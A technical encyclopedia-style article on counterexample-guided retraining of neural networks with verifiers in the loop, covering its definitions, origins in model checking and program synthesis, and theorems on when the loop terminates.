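# Counterexample-guided retraining of neural networks with verifiers in the training loop

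## The loop, its parts and its origins

Counterexample-guided retraining, also called counterexample-guided repair, is a method for making a neural network obey a stated rule. A search program looks for inputs on which the trained network breaks the rule, further training corrects the network on those inputs, and the program searches again. The cycle repeats until the program either proves that no violating input exists or merely fails to find one.

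Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs on a finite set of examples are close to the desired ones. This does not guarantee how the network behaves between the examples. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* that a network can break a rule that all its training examples follow. For instance, the examples may all come from a function that only rises, but the network's output may still fall somewhere.

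Their case study is a database index. A database keeps its records sorted by key. A network can predict a key's position in that order, and the database then searches near the prediction. The prediction must fall within a fixed number of slots of the true position, even for keys the database does not contain. There are infinitely many such keys, so no training set can cover them all.

### Properties and counterexamples

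A *property* is a set of allowed inputs together with the outputs the network may give on them. The index needs one property for each pair of neighbouring stored keys. The allowed inputs are all keys from one to the other, and the permitted outputs run from ε slots below the lower key's position to ε slots above the higher key's position, where ε is the error the user tolerates. A collection of properties is a *specification*. In image recognition, a typical property covers every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount per pixel, and permits only outputs that score the correct label highest.

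A *satisfaction function* turns each output into a number that is non-negative exactly when the property holds at that input. If an output y has to stay between l and h, the smaller of y − l and h − y will do: it measures the distance to the nearer limit and goes negative outside the limits. A *counterexample* is an allowed input on which the network violates the property, so the satisfaction function is negative there. A *worst-case counterexample* is one where the function is as low as it gets anywhere in the allowed set. (Which input counts as worst can depend on the satisfaction function chosen, since one property admits many.)

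With these definitions, checking a property becomes the problem of minimising the satisfaction function over all allowed inputs, as in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023). If the minimum is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a worst-case counterexample, which the paper calls "most-violating".

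### Attacks and verifiers

An *attack*, or falsifier, searches for a counterexample by trying out inputs. A common kind starts somewhere in the allowed set and repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that lowers the satisfaction function, moving it back whenever it leaves the set. If the value drops below zero, the input is a counterexample, and running the network on it once confirms this. If the value never drops below zero, a counterexample may still exist, because the search may have got stuck in a local minimum when there were lower values elsewhere.

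A verifier, by contrast, can prove things about all the allowed inputs at once. Many verifiers do it by computing bounds that enclose every output the network could produce on a region. If even the worst output inside the bounds is acceptable, the property holds throughout the region. The terms for verifiers are as follows:

- A *sound* verifier never reports a property as proved when it fails.
- A *complete* verifier is sound and, given enough time, either proves the property or returns a real counterexample.
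- An *incomplete* verifier is sound but may answer "unknown", usually because its bounds are loose: they admit outputs that the network never produces, and some of those would violate the property.
- An *early-exit* verifier is a complete verifier that returns the first counterexample it meets, however mild.

Complete verification is possible for networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. For example, a standard solver can check the network and the property when they are written as a mixed-integer linear program. Boetius and colleagues say that early-exit verifiers are readily available but verifiers that find worst-case counterexamples are not, so they had to modify an existing verifier, ERAN, to find them.

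Boetius and colleagues also use the word "sound" in a different sense. They call a program that searches for counterexamples sound if it computes valid *upper* bounds on the minimum of the satisfaction function. The function's value at any allowed input is such a bound, because the minimum cannot be higher than a value the function takes. They therefore count an attack as "sound but incomplete", even though it can never prove a property. The incomplete verifiers described above prove properties from *lower* bounds, and the paper's two categories, verifier and falsifier, do not cover them.

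### The steps of the loop

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Search the allowed inputs of each property for counterexamples, using an attack, a verifier, or an attack first and a verifier once the attack comes up empty.
3. Record whatever turns up in a *counterexample pool*, which holds the counterexamples from all rounds so far.
4. Retrain so that the network no longer violates the property on the inputs in the pool. This is the *removal step*.
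5. Search the retrained network again. One search followed by one retraining makes a *round*.
6. Stop when a search returns nothing, or when time runs out.

The old counterexamples stay in the pool because all of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so changing the output at one input generally changes it at others. An input that satisfied a property after round three can violate it after round four. When a property holds after one round but fails after a later one, the failure is called a *regression* (unrelated to linear regression). The pool helps prevent violations only at the inputs it contains. Retraining can create violations at inputs that no search has checked, so step 5 has to cover the whole allowed set.

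Some implementations also require a *margin*, meaning that the satisfaction function must exceed zero by a set amount at the recorded counterexamples. A network that only just meets the requirement at a recorded input may well violate it at a nearby one.

The final guarantee depends on the last search. If a sound verifier proves that the network meets its specification, the user has that proof and may also have a *certificate*, a stored object, such as a list of bounds for every layer, that a third party can use to recheck the result. If the last search was only an attack, the user knows only that this attack found no counterexample. The loop can also fail because the removal step doesn't correct the recorded inputs or because each search keeps producing new counterexamples.

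### Repair as constrained optimisation

A network that outputs the same harmless value everywhere satisfies many properties and is useless. Repair therefore has a second aim, which is to keep the network good at its task. Boetius and colleagues express this through a performance measure J(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together and lower values are better. J might be the training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, s for the satisfaction function and X for the set of allowed inputs. Repair is then the problem

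> minimise J(θ) subject to s(f(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The problem is difficult because the condition must hold for every input in X, and X usually contains infinitely many. Each input contributes a constraint, which makes this a *robust optimisation* problem, and no training procedure can go through the constraints one at a time.

The loop gets around this by working with a finite selection. After N searches the pool contains the inputs x₁, …, xₙ (n = N if each search returned one), and the removal step solves

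> minimise J(θ) subject to s(f(xᵢ; θ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, n.

Each removal step solves the full retraining problem with nearly all of its constraints left out. The verifier then checks whether the solution also satisfies the missing constraints. If the solution violates any of them, the verifier returns one, and the next removal step includes it. When a specification has several properties, each property has its own constraints and its own check.

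The best J under the finite list of constraints is never worse than the best J under the full list, because dropping constraints doesn't rule out any solutions. So if a best solution to the finite problem passes the full check, it is also a best solution to the full problem, and the network has lost no more performance than the property requires. This argument assumes that the removal step finds the minimum and meets every constraint on its list, but gradient-based training of a large network guarantees neither.

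Boetius and colleagues illustrate the loop with a one-weight model, f(x) = θ − x, whose output must be non-negative for all inputs x between 0 and 1. The output can serve as the satisfaction function. The performance measure is J(θ) = |θ|, so θ should stay as close to zero as the property allows.

With no constraints yet, training sets θ = 0, so the model is f(x) = −x, which is negative everywhere except at x = 0. A worst-case verifier searches for the lowest output and returns x = 1, where f(1) = −1. That input goes into the pool and adds the constraint θ − 1 ≥ 0. Retraining picks the θ with the smallest absolute value that meets this constraint, which is θ = 1. The model is now f(x) = 1 − x, and its lowest value on the interval is 0, again at x = 1. Since the property allows zero, the verifier has proved it, and the loop stops after one retraining.

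One counterexample was enough here because it was the right one: any θ that satisfies the constraint at x = 1 satisfies it at every smaller x as well. Had the search returned x = 0.3, retraining would have set θ = 0.3 and left every input above 0.3 in violation. (An early-exit verifier is free to return such points, and with an unlucky sequence of them the loop on this very model never ends.)

### Ways to retrain

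The optimisation problem does not specify how training should meet the constraints, and researchers have settled on several methods. Some have a verifier compute new weights directly, but most methods use ordinary gradient training and differ in what they supply to it.

The oldest method adds the counterexamples to the training data. Each one needs a label (a target output), but a property usually allows a range of outputs rather than specifying one. For the database index, Wei and colleagues can derive labels from the specification, because the true position of any key lies between those of its stored neighbours. In other cases, someone has to choose the label. The network may also fail to fit the new examples. Suppose, in the one-weight model, that training adds the example "input 1, target 0" and minimises |θ| plus the squared error on that example. The result is θ = 0.5, a compromise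 that still violates the property at x = 1.

A second method changes the loss (the quantity that training minimises) to penalise violations at the recorded inputs. It needs no labels, because the satisfaction function already measures how bad a violation is. The penalty must be large enough. In the one-weight model, a small penalty leaves θ at 0, and a sufficiently large one moves it to 1.

The first two methods act on single points. The third, *certified training*, uses a *bound-based loss*, computed from a verifier's guaranteed bounds on the output over a whole input region. In the one-weight model, the lowest output over the interval is θ − 1, and raising that bound to zero gives θ = 1 without a search for counterexamples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using this widely known verifier for control problems, describes a version that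 divides the input domain into *cells*, bounds each cell separately, and splits cells further during training. Counterexamples can still add a term to the loss as an additional safeguard.

The tutorial argues for using bounds on the grounds that training on counterexamples alone does not reliably produce networks that a verifier can verify. This is plausible because correcting a network at individual points does not tighten its bounds, so the network may satisfy its property everywhere while the verifier still fails to prove it.

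Wei and colleagues got the opposite result in the one comparison they report. They trained the same four-layer network in two ways to index 145,000 integer keys. Adding labelled counterexamples to the data produced a verified index in 4 hours, while training with a loss term computed from the verifier's bounds had not succeeded when it timed out at 24 hours. The comparison covers only one network, which is easy to search because its input is a single number. They give a similar explanation, that networks for computer systems typically take fewer than a dozen inputs and good counterexamples are easy to find in so small a space. The comparison is weak evidence about networks with large inputs, where points cover much less of the space.

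### Where the loop came from

Learning from a failed check predates its use on neural networks. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), applied it to model checking, a method for automatically verifying hardware and software designs. A realistic design has far too many states to examine, so the checker works on an abstract model that merges states. The abstract model permits everything the real design can do and some things it cannot. A proof on the abstract model therefore also holds for the design, but a counterexample may be *spurious*, meaning that it exists only because states were merged.

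Their illustration is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", lets the abstract light stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does. When the checker finds a spurious counterexample like this, the method splits a merged state to remove the false behaviour and checks again. When the counterexample is real, the method reports it and stops. The loop changes only the abstraction and does not repair the design. On a Fujitsu circuit design of about 500 latches, the method exposed a subtle error after three such refinements.

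The other half of the loop came from program synthesis. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a method in which a programmer writes a partial program with holes, plus a slow but obviously correct version to serve as the specification. One solver proposes values for the holes, and another looks for an input on which the completed program and the specification disagree. Any such input constrains the next proposal. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008), a later paper from the same line of work, uses the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which control researchers still use for the neural version.

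The retraining loop is very nearly this method with weights in place of holes, but the two differ importantly in their inputs. The 2006 method handles programs with bounded inputs, so a candidate can fail on only finitely many of them, and a loop that keeps every failing input must eventually run out of new ones. Neural networks take real numbers as inputs, and Boetius and colleagues note that the termination results for synthesis do not carry over.

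Pulina and Tacchella brought both strands to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). They trained a network with three hidden neurons on 141 simulated examples to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. Every training example lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they wanted to verify that every prediction did too. The network was good by the usual statistical standard, with a typical error of 0.024 metres. But the tightest range their tool could prove was ±0.575 metres, and it found an actual input whose prediction fell outside ±0.55 metres.

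Pulina and Tacchella's work, which later papers cite as an early case of adding counterexamples to the training set, added only spurious ones. Their verifier replaced the network with a coarser version that enclosed it. When an input made the coarse version break the limits but not the network itself, they added that input to the training data. They reasoned that an input where the coarse version fails is probably a weak spot of the real network too. When the network itself broke the limits, the tool reported "unsafe" and stopped, as Clarke and colleagues' method does.

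They first tested this by hand, labelling each such input with the correct position from the simulator. Adding one example reduced the provable range from ±0.575 to ±0.4, and adding a second reduced it to ±0.355. In each round they also retrained ten networks with a randomly chosen input instead, which gave ranges of ±0.47 to ±0.6 in the first round and ±0.4 to ±0.56 in the second. The spread among these networks shows how much retraining alone can shift the result, but none of the twenty did as well as the network given the targeted input in the same round.

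The first of those inputs was spurious only for the loose property. The network's output there was 0.484 metres, inside the ±0.575 range under test but well outside the desired ±0.35, while the simulator gave 0.17. The input was therefore a genuine counterexample to the strict property, which makes it easier to understand why it helped.

The automated version had no simulator and labelled each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. It worked less well, reaching ±0.45, and neither version reached ±0.35. Pulina and Tacchella said they had no theoretical explanation for the improvement. They also reported that adding a single example sometimes left the tool unable to confirm limits it had proved before, an early sign of regression.

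*Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, a blog commentary on the paper, raises two fair objections. First, a designer who only wants outputs within a range can clip them to that range and skip the verification. Second, the automated loop trains a new network for every spurious counterexample it finds, which is practical when training takes 0.64 seconds but hard to imagine when it takes weeks.

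Retraining driven by real counterexamples came later. Boetius and colleagues trace their general algorithm, which alternates between full verification and removing counterexamples, to work by Goldberger and colleagues in 2020.

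## Theorems on whether the loop stops

The loop's definition doesn't guarantee that it ends, because each retrained network may fail on a new input. Boetius and colleagues, who did the main theoretical work on this problem, prove that the loop stops for some very simple models and construct examples in which it runs forever. They leave open the case that matters most in practice, an ordinary neural network with a bounded set of inputs.

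They analyse an idealised loop in which every removal step succeeds and the verifier returns a worst-case counterexample whenever the property fails. A negative value of the satisfaction function g(θ, x) means that the network with weights θ violates the property at input x. Training without constraints gives the weights θ₀, the verifier returns a counterexample x₁, retraining gives θ₁, and so on.

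### What the loop has achieved if it stops

The best weights for the pool are also the best for the full problem if they pass the full check. Gradient training usually finds only a *local* minimum, which means weights that no small change can improve. Boetius and colleagues show that a local minimum for the pool is also a local minimum for the full problem if it passes the full check.

Suppose θ is a local minimum of the removal problem and the verifier proves the property for it. Any nearby weights that satisfy the property everywhere also satisfy it on the pool, so none of them can have a lower J than θ. Therefore θ is also a local minimum of the full problem. This holds for every model and every property.

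If a user interrupts the loop, the current network still violates the property, and its J is at best a lower bound on the J of a fully repaired network.

### Models simple enough to force an end

Suppose that, for any fixed weights, g is linear in the input, and that the allowed inputs form a closed polytope, a bounded region with flat sides and finitely many corners. An interval and a box are both polytopes. Linear regression models and linear support vector machines meet the first condition, provided the property's limits on the output are linear too. So do deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or similar units between them. For all of these the loop must stop, and the proof takes three steps:

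1. A linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst-case counterexample is a corner.
2. There are only finitely many corners. If the loop ran long enough, the verifier would have to return some corner a second time.
3. That corner has been in the pool since its first appearance, so the latest removal step made g non-negative there. But the corner is where g is lowest. Hence g is non-negative everywhere, and the verifier has just proved the property.

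If several inputs tie for the lowest value, a solver may return one that is not a corner. The termination argument still holds. A linear function that reaches its minimum in the interior of an edge or face is constant on that whole edge or face, so once the network passes at one recorded point in that interior, no other point there can be the worst violation. Because a polytope has finitely many edges and faces, the solver can return only finitely many such points.

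The proof puts no condition on J or on how g depends on the weights. A deep linear network is complicated to train because it multiplies its weights together, but only its dependence on the input matters here.

The proof also bounds the number of counterexamples by the number of corners. An interval has two corners, and a box with five inputs has 32. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the box of allowed images has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶. For models with that many inputs, the theorem guarantees that the loop stops, but not that it stops within a human lifetime.

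Boetius and colleagues extend the result to single neurons with a ReLU or a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function), a class that includes linear classifiers. Such a neuron is monotone in each input, although it is not linear. If the other inputs stay fixed, raising one input either never lowers the output or never raises it.

In a box of allowed inputs, any worst-case counterexample can be moved to a corner without increasing g. We slide its first coordinate in whichever direction does not increase g until it hits a wall of the box, keep it there, and do the same with each remaining coordinate in turn. Since g has not increased, the corner is also a worst-case counterexample. The theorem assumes that the verifier returns a corner whenever there is a choice, and this procedure finds one with little computation. The rest of the proof is the same as for linear models, except that the allowed set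 has to be a box, because in a polytope with slanted sides the sliding could get stuck before it reaches a corner.

Two ReLU units are enough to make the argument fail. The sum max(0, x − c) + max(0, c − x) equals |x − c|, which is lowest at x = c. Because c is a weight, retraining can move this minimum anywhere in the allowed interval. The verifier then has infinitely many possible answers, so counting them no longer proves that the loop stops.

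### Inputs without a limit

For inputs that can be arbitrarily large, Boetius and colleagues show that the loop can run forever even with a perfect removal step and a worst-case verifier. Their core example has one weight and two ReLU units:

> minimise max(0, −θ) subject to max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1 ≥ 0 for every real number x.

J is zero for every θ ≥ 0, so training may begin at θ₀ = 0. The left-hand side of the constraint then takes its minimum value, −1, at every x ≥ 0. Suppose the verifier returns x₁ = 0. At this input the constraint becomes |θ| ≥ 1, which both θ = 1 and θ = −1 satisfy. Since J(1) = 0 and J(−1) = 1, the removal step selects θ₁ = 1.

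With θ = 1, the constraint fails for every x ≥ 1, again by the full amount. The verifier returns x₂ = 1, which rules out every θ between −1 and 2, and the removal step picks θ₂ = 2. The weight then increases to 3, 4, and so on without end.

No θ ≥ 0 solves the problem, because any input above θ violates the constraint. Values between −1 and 0 also fail at large inputs. Only θ ≤ −1 works, because the second ReLU unit alone then contributes at least 1, and the best of these values is θ = −1. The loop starts one unit away from this solution and moves further away in every round. Breaking the ties differently doesn't help, because each new counterexample is at least as large as the current θ, and each new θ exceeds every recorded counterexample by at least 1.

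The example works because every finite pool has a repair with an objective value of zero, namely some large enough θ. Only the full infinite list of constraints rules out all of these repairs, and the loop's pool is always finite.

The result has limited bearing on practice because real specifications nearly always bound the inputs, since sensors and pixels have ranges. The construction is also a little artificial. Boetius and colleagues give a version with two trainable weights, but one of its outputs depends on the product of the two, which is not how standard networks are built. The loop in this version also stops if the removal step happens to set one of the weights to exactly zero. Their version for a standard fully connected network retrains a single bias (a constant that a unit adds to its input) and freezes everything else.

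### Counterexamples that are not the worst

Even on a bounded input set, the loop can run forever if the verifier may return any counterexample. The proof uses the one-weight model from the previous section, f(x) = θ − x on the interval from 0 to 1 with J(θ) = |θ|, which needed only one retraining with a worst-case verifier.

Suppose instead that an early-exit verifier returns the inputs 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting with 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3. The removal step always sets θ to the largest recorded input, because that is the smallest value that satisfies the pool. The next input is slightly larger, so it is a counterexample and the verifier may return it. θ approaches 1/2 from below, while the solution is θ = 1, and the violation at x = 1 never falls below 1/2.

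This verifier is almost as unhelpful as a correct one can be. If it picked at random among all the remaining counterexamples, θ would approach 1, with the gap halving on average each round. But θ would almost surely never reach 1, because J pushes it down to the largest recorded input each time. Requiring a margin can prevent this kind of endless approach, as *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) shows for controllers.

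This result addresses a different question from an older one in program synthesis with which it appears to conflict. In *Are There Good Mistakes?*, Jha and Seshia (2014) compared synthesis from arbitrary counterexamples with synthesis from minimal ones, which are the smallest in some chosen ordering and include worst-case counterexamples as a special case. They found that minimal counterexamples do not enlarge the set of program spaces in which the method can succeed. Their result concerns what synthesis can achieve in a given space of programs, whereas the removal step in Boetius and colleagues' example follows one fixed rule, to minimise J, which can fail on a bad sequence of inputs.

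Boetius and colleagues' results come to this:

| Model | Allowed inputs | Counterexamples | Must the loop stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Closed polytope | Worst-case | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear classifier | Box | Worst-case, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst-case | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst-case | No |
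| Any, even a linear model | Any, even an interval | Arbitrary (early-exit) | No |

A "no" means that at least one run never ends. Typical runs may still end, and in the same paper's experiments, repair with early-exit verifiers usually did.

### Ordinary networks on bounded inputs

The open row describes nearly all practical repair, and neither of Boetius and colleagues' techniques applies to it. The corner argument fails because the worst input can lie anywhere and moves when the weights change. The runaway argument fails because counterexamples in a bounded set cannot diverge to infinity.

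Operations researchers have studied the same loop for much longer, as the Blankenship–Falk algorithm for *semi-infinite programming*, which is optimisation with finitely many unknowns and infinitely many constraints. *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) summarises what is known about its convergence. If the unknowns and the inputs both range over closed, bounded sets, all the functions are continuous, and the algorithm solves both of its subproblems exactly, then the value of J rises towards the true optimum. But the algorithm may not reach a point that satisfies all the constraints in any finite number of rounds.

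*Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) states a companion theorem that either the algorithm stops at an optimal solution or every accumulation point of its successive solutions is optimal. Neural networks with ReLU units are continuous, so the theorem applies to them as long as the weights stay in a bounded region. The weights stay bounded if J is the distance from the original weights and some repair exists, because no removal step can then leave the weights further from the original ones than the full repair would.

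*An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (Seidel and Küfer, 2019) gives a short proof that if the weights converge, the limit satisfies every constraint. In each round the verifier finds the input where g is most negative, and in every later round g is non-negative at that input. Late in the run the weights hardly change between rounds, so g hardly changes either, and it must have been only slightly negative when the verifier found the input. Since g was lowest there, the network violated the property only slightly at any input, and in the limit it does not violate the property at all.

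The proof relies on the violation at the returned inputs limiting the violation at every other input, which an early-exit verifier does not guarantee. In the stalled example, the violation at the returned inputs shrinks to zero without limiting the violation at x = 1. The proof would also work with a search that always returned an input with, say, at least half the worst violation. *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (2023) derives a convergence rate for an inexact search of this general kind, but only for convex problems, and neural network repair is not convex.

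A loop that converges in the limit may still never stop. Seidel and Küfer give an example with bounded sets and exact worst-case counterexamples in which the loop never ends. In the notation used here, the model is f(x) = x² − 2θ₁x + θ₂, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. It must be non-negative for x between −1 and 1, both weights must lie in the same range, and J is −θ₁ + 1.5θ₂. The curve's lowest point is at x = θ₁, so that is always the worst input. The best solution is θ₁ = 1/3, θ₂ = 1/9.

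In successive rounds, θ₁ takes the values 1, 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16. From the third value on, each is the midpoint of two earlier ones, so its denominator is a power of two. θ₁ therefore never equals 1/3, though it gets arbitrarily close. After about 20 rounds, the error is around one millionth.

That model is quadratic, but ReLU units can produce the same behaviour. Take

> f(x) = max(0, x − θ) + max(0, θ − x) + θ − 1,

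which must be non-negative for x between 0 and 1, with J(θ) = |θ|. The two ReLU terms add up to |x − θ|, so the worst input is x = θ, where the output is θ − 1. Only θ ≥ 1 will do. Starting from θ = 0, the counterexample is x = 0, where the constraint reads 2θ ≥ 1, and retraining gives θ = 1/2. The next counterexample is x = 1/2, which gives θ = 3/4, and then come 7/8 and 15/16. Each round halves the distance to the solution and none closes it.

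This network falls outside the open case because a single weight θ serves as three different biases. If training may move the three biases separately, and J is the squared distance from their starting values, the loop stops after one round, in which each bias rises by a third and the output becomes non-negative on the whole interval. The example shows that a bounded input set, ReLU units and worst-case counterexamples do not by themselves guarantee that the loop stops. A termination theorem for ordinary networks would need another assumption, perhaps that all the weights can change independently or that J is restricted.

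Even when the loop reaches the optimal value, it can be slow to get there. Turan and colleagues reproduce a problem by Mitsos with one unknown between 0 and 6 and one constraint for each number between 2 and 6. Its optimal value is 8. Adding the worst-violated constraint each time raises the value from 4 to 4.19, then to 4.38, and it reaches 8 only in the 28th iteration. Adding just the constraint at 2 would have given 8 immediately. Choosing the worst violation is therefore safe but not necessarily efficient. Turan and colleagues instead look for the constraint that raises the optimal value most. Finding it exactly may be as hard as solving the original problem, so they use an approximate search.

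Whether the loop always terminates for ordinary networks still seems to be an open question in late 2026. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite Boetius and colleagues when they write that repair by fine-tuning forfeits "any guarantees of termination or progress". This slightly overstates the theorems, which neither prove nor refute the bounded case. Kresse and colleagues prove that their own method terminates, though possibly with the answer "unknown". It doesn't retrain anything, but patches a controller with finitely many cells, each with one fixed action.

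*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers how hard it is to decide whether a network can be repaired. Checking a fixed network means deciding whether all inputs satisfy a condition, while repair also requires deciding whether there are weights for which they do, and the weights multiply one another from layer to layer. Wurm's initial classification puts this problem in the second level of the "real hierarchy", which consists of statements of the form "there are real numbers such that for all other real numbers ...". Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can settle any such statement about polynomials in finite time, though far too slowly for real networks. Whether a repair exists is therefore decidable in principle, but it is not known how this particular loop behaves.

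### When retraining falls short

All the positive theorems assume that the removal step always succeeds. In step 3 of the proof for linear models, the repeated corner satisfies its constraint only because retraining has enforced it. If retraining only reduces the violation at that corner without eliminating it, the verifier can return the same corner in every round.

The one-weight model f(x) = θ − x shows how this happens. Adding the labelled example "input 1, target 0" to its training data, as in the previous section, moves θ only to 1/2. The verifier therefore returns x = 1 again, and adding a second copy of the example gives θ = 3/4. With n copies, θ = 1 − 1/(2n), which is below 1 for every n. The loop therefore never ends, even though the model is linear, the interval has only two corners and the verifier is perfect.

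Gradient training can also fail to make any progress. In the two-weight version of the example with unbounded inputs, g is flat around the worst counterexamples, so its gradient there is zero. Boetius and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods cannot remove these counterexamples. Such a method would get stuck in a removal step and never reach the endless climb. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on repairing networks by attaching small patches, notes more generally that retraining is not guaranteed to fix the known errors or to avoid adding new ones.

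Boetius and colleagues' experiment on 100 linear regression models from a database index gives an idea of how often this matters. Each model's predictions must stay within a set error. Since the input is a single number, each property covers an interval of inputs, and the model satisfies the property if it does so at both ends of the interval. Two constraints per property therefore replace the infinite list. With the squared error as J, this is a quadratic program, which a standard solver can solve exactly without a loop.

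They compared this method with SpecRepair, an earlier tool from the same group, and with the version of Ouroboros that Tan, Zhu and Guo published in 2021. Both are loops that retrain by gradient descent. The table gives the share of models that satisfied the specification at the end, including those that satisfied it from the start.

| Method | Allowed error 100 | Allowed error 150 |
|---|---|---|
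| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, so at the tighter limit no loop could have repaired 28% of the models. SpecRepair also failed on 14% of the models that had a possible repair, counted as a share of all models, and Ouroboros failed on 42%. These are linear models on intervals, the easiest case in the theory, where an ideal loop needs at most two counterexamples per property. The retraining is the most likely cause of the missed repairs.

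## Conditions that guarantee stopping

When the loop runs forever on bounded inputs, new counterexamples get ever closer to old ones, and each retraining corrects less than the one before. The loop must stop if something keeps the counterexamples at least a fixed distance apart, because only finitely many such points fit in a bounded space. Keeping successive weights apart also guarantees stopping, as does allowing only finitely many inputs or networks from the outset, but all of these conditions have drawbacks.

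### Keeping the counterexamples apart

As before, g(θ, x) is the value of the satisfaction function at input x for a network with weights θ. The argument rests on two assumptions. After every removal step, g is at least t at every recorded input, where t is a fixed positive margin. And for every network the loop produces, g changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. (The smallest L for which this is true is the *Lipschitz constant* of g in the input.)

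Suppose the search finds a new counterexample x after some round. Then g is negative at x but at least t at every recorded counterexample, a difference of more than t. Since g changes by at most L per unit of distance, x must lie more than t/L from every recorded counterexample.

It remains to count how many points can lie that far apart. Draw a ball of radius t/(2L) around each counterexample. These balls do not overlap. If the allowed inputs lie in a ball of radius R, all the small balls lie in a ball of radius R + t/(2L). In d dimensions volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the number K of counterexamples satisfies

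> K · (t/(2L))^d ≤ (R + t/(2L))^d, and therefore K ≤ (2RL/t + 1)^d.

This guarantee does not depend on the performance measure J. The counterexamples need not be the worst ones, so an early-exit verifier is sufficient. With several properties, the bound holds for each one separately, and the total bound is their sum.

In the one-weight model f(x) = θ − x on the interval from 0 to 1, L is 1 and R is 1/2, so the formula gives 11 for t = 0.1. Only ten points fit, because they must be strictly more than 0.1 apart. The early-exit verifier that kept this model below θ = 1/2 forever can no longer do so. Its first answer, 1/6, raises θ to 0.267, its next usable answer, 3/10, raises it to 0.4, and the one after that, 9/22, raises it to 0.509. Every input in the verifier's sequence then satisfies the property, so it has to return a larger input. The margin also ends the run of the ReLU example in which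 each round halved the distance to the solution. In that run θ now takes the values 0.55, 0.825, 0.9625 and 1.031, and the last is a repair.

For larger problems, the bound is finite but too large to be useful. With R = 1, L = 10 and t = 0.1, one input gives at most 201 counterexamples and two inputs give at most 40,401. Five inputs give at most 201⁵, or about 3 × 10¹¹, which would take about ten thousand years at one round per second.

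The margin reduces performance. If the removal step finds true minima, the final J lies between the best value possible without a margin and the best value possible with margin t everywhere, which in the one-weight model means between 1 and 1.1. Too large a margin can also make repair impossible when a repair without it exists. However, halving t multiplies the bound for five inputs by nearly 32.

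The assumption about L is harder to guarantee. Every ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but the argument needs a single constant that covers every network the loop can produce, and ordinary training doesn't provide one. If the Lipschitz constants grow from round to round, the cleared balls shrink and infinitely many counterexamples may fit. Limiting the size of the weights fixes this, because a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. That product is usually a large overestimate, which inflates the bound on K. Limiting the Lipschitz constant can also rule out every repair. For example, if one property requires an output of at least 1 at some input and another requires at most 0 at an input 0.01 away, a network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 100 to satisfy both.

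### Keeping the weights apart

The published version of this argument relies on counting sets of weights instead of inputs. In *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, Mutapcic and Boyd (2009) study designs that must work for every value of some uncertain quantity, such as an antenna array whose elements may be slightly out of place. Their loop is the retraining loop with the design in place of the weights and the uncertain quantity in place of the input. It tolerates small violations, stopping once the worst violation anywhere is at most t, and requires no margin at the recorded inputs.

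If the loop continues after round k, the network with weights θₖ violates the property by more than t at its worst input, and that input is added to the pool. Every later network satisfies the property there, so its margin g, which is negative when the property is violated, is more than t higher at that input than it was with θₖ. If g at any fixed input changes by at most G per unit of distance between weights, every later set of weights lies more than t/G from θₖ. Balls of radius t/(2G) around the weights from these rounds therefore do not overlap. If the weight vector has n entries and stays inside a ball of radius R, comparing volumes shows that at most (2RG/t + 1)ⁿ rounds can end with a violation above t.

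Mutapcic and Boyd give a smaller bound, (RG/t + 1)ⁿ. This looks like a slip, since they define the small balls by their diameter but then use that diameter as the radius when computing the volume. With one weight, R = G = 1 and t = 0.1, their bound is 11 points, but 20 points more than 0.1 apart fit between −1 and 1. The conclusion that the loop stops still holds.

Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, adapt the proof and give the correct factor of 2. Their bound, (2RL/t + 1)^d, has the same form as the one for counterexamples above, but it applies to a loop that does not retrain the network. That loop searches for a small change that would, for example, get a rejected loan application approved, and keep it approved if the bank's network shifted slightly. The points that must lie apart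 are successive proposals for the changed application. The bound on counterexamples in retraining follows from a simple variation on these two proofs, but does not seem to have been published as a theorem about neural network repair.

Mutapcic and Boyd write about convex problems, but they point out that convergence doesn't depend on convexity, which only keeps the optimisation step tractable. Their argument therefore also covers neural networks, provided the weights stay bounded and every removal step succeeds.

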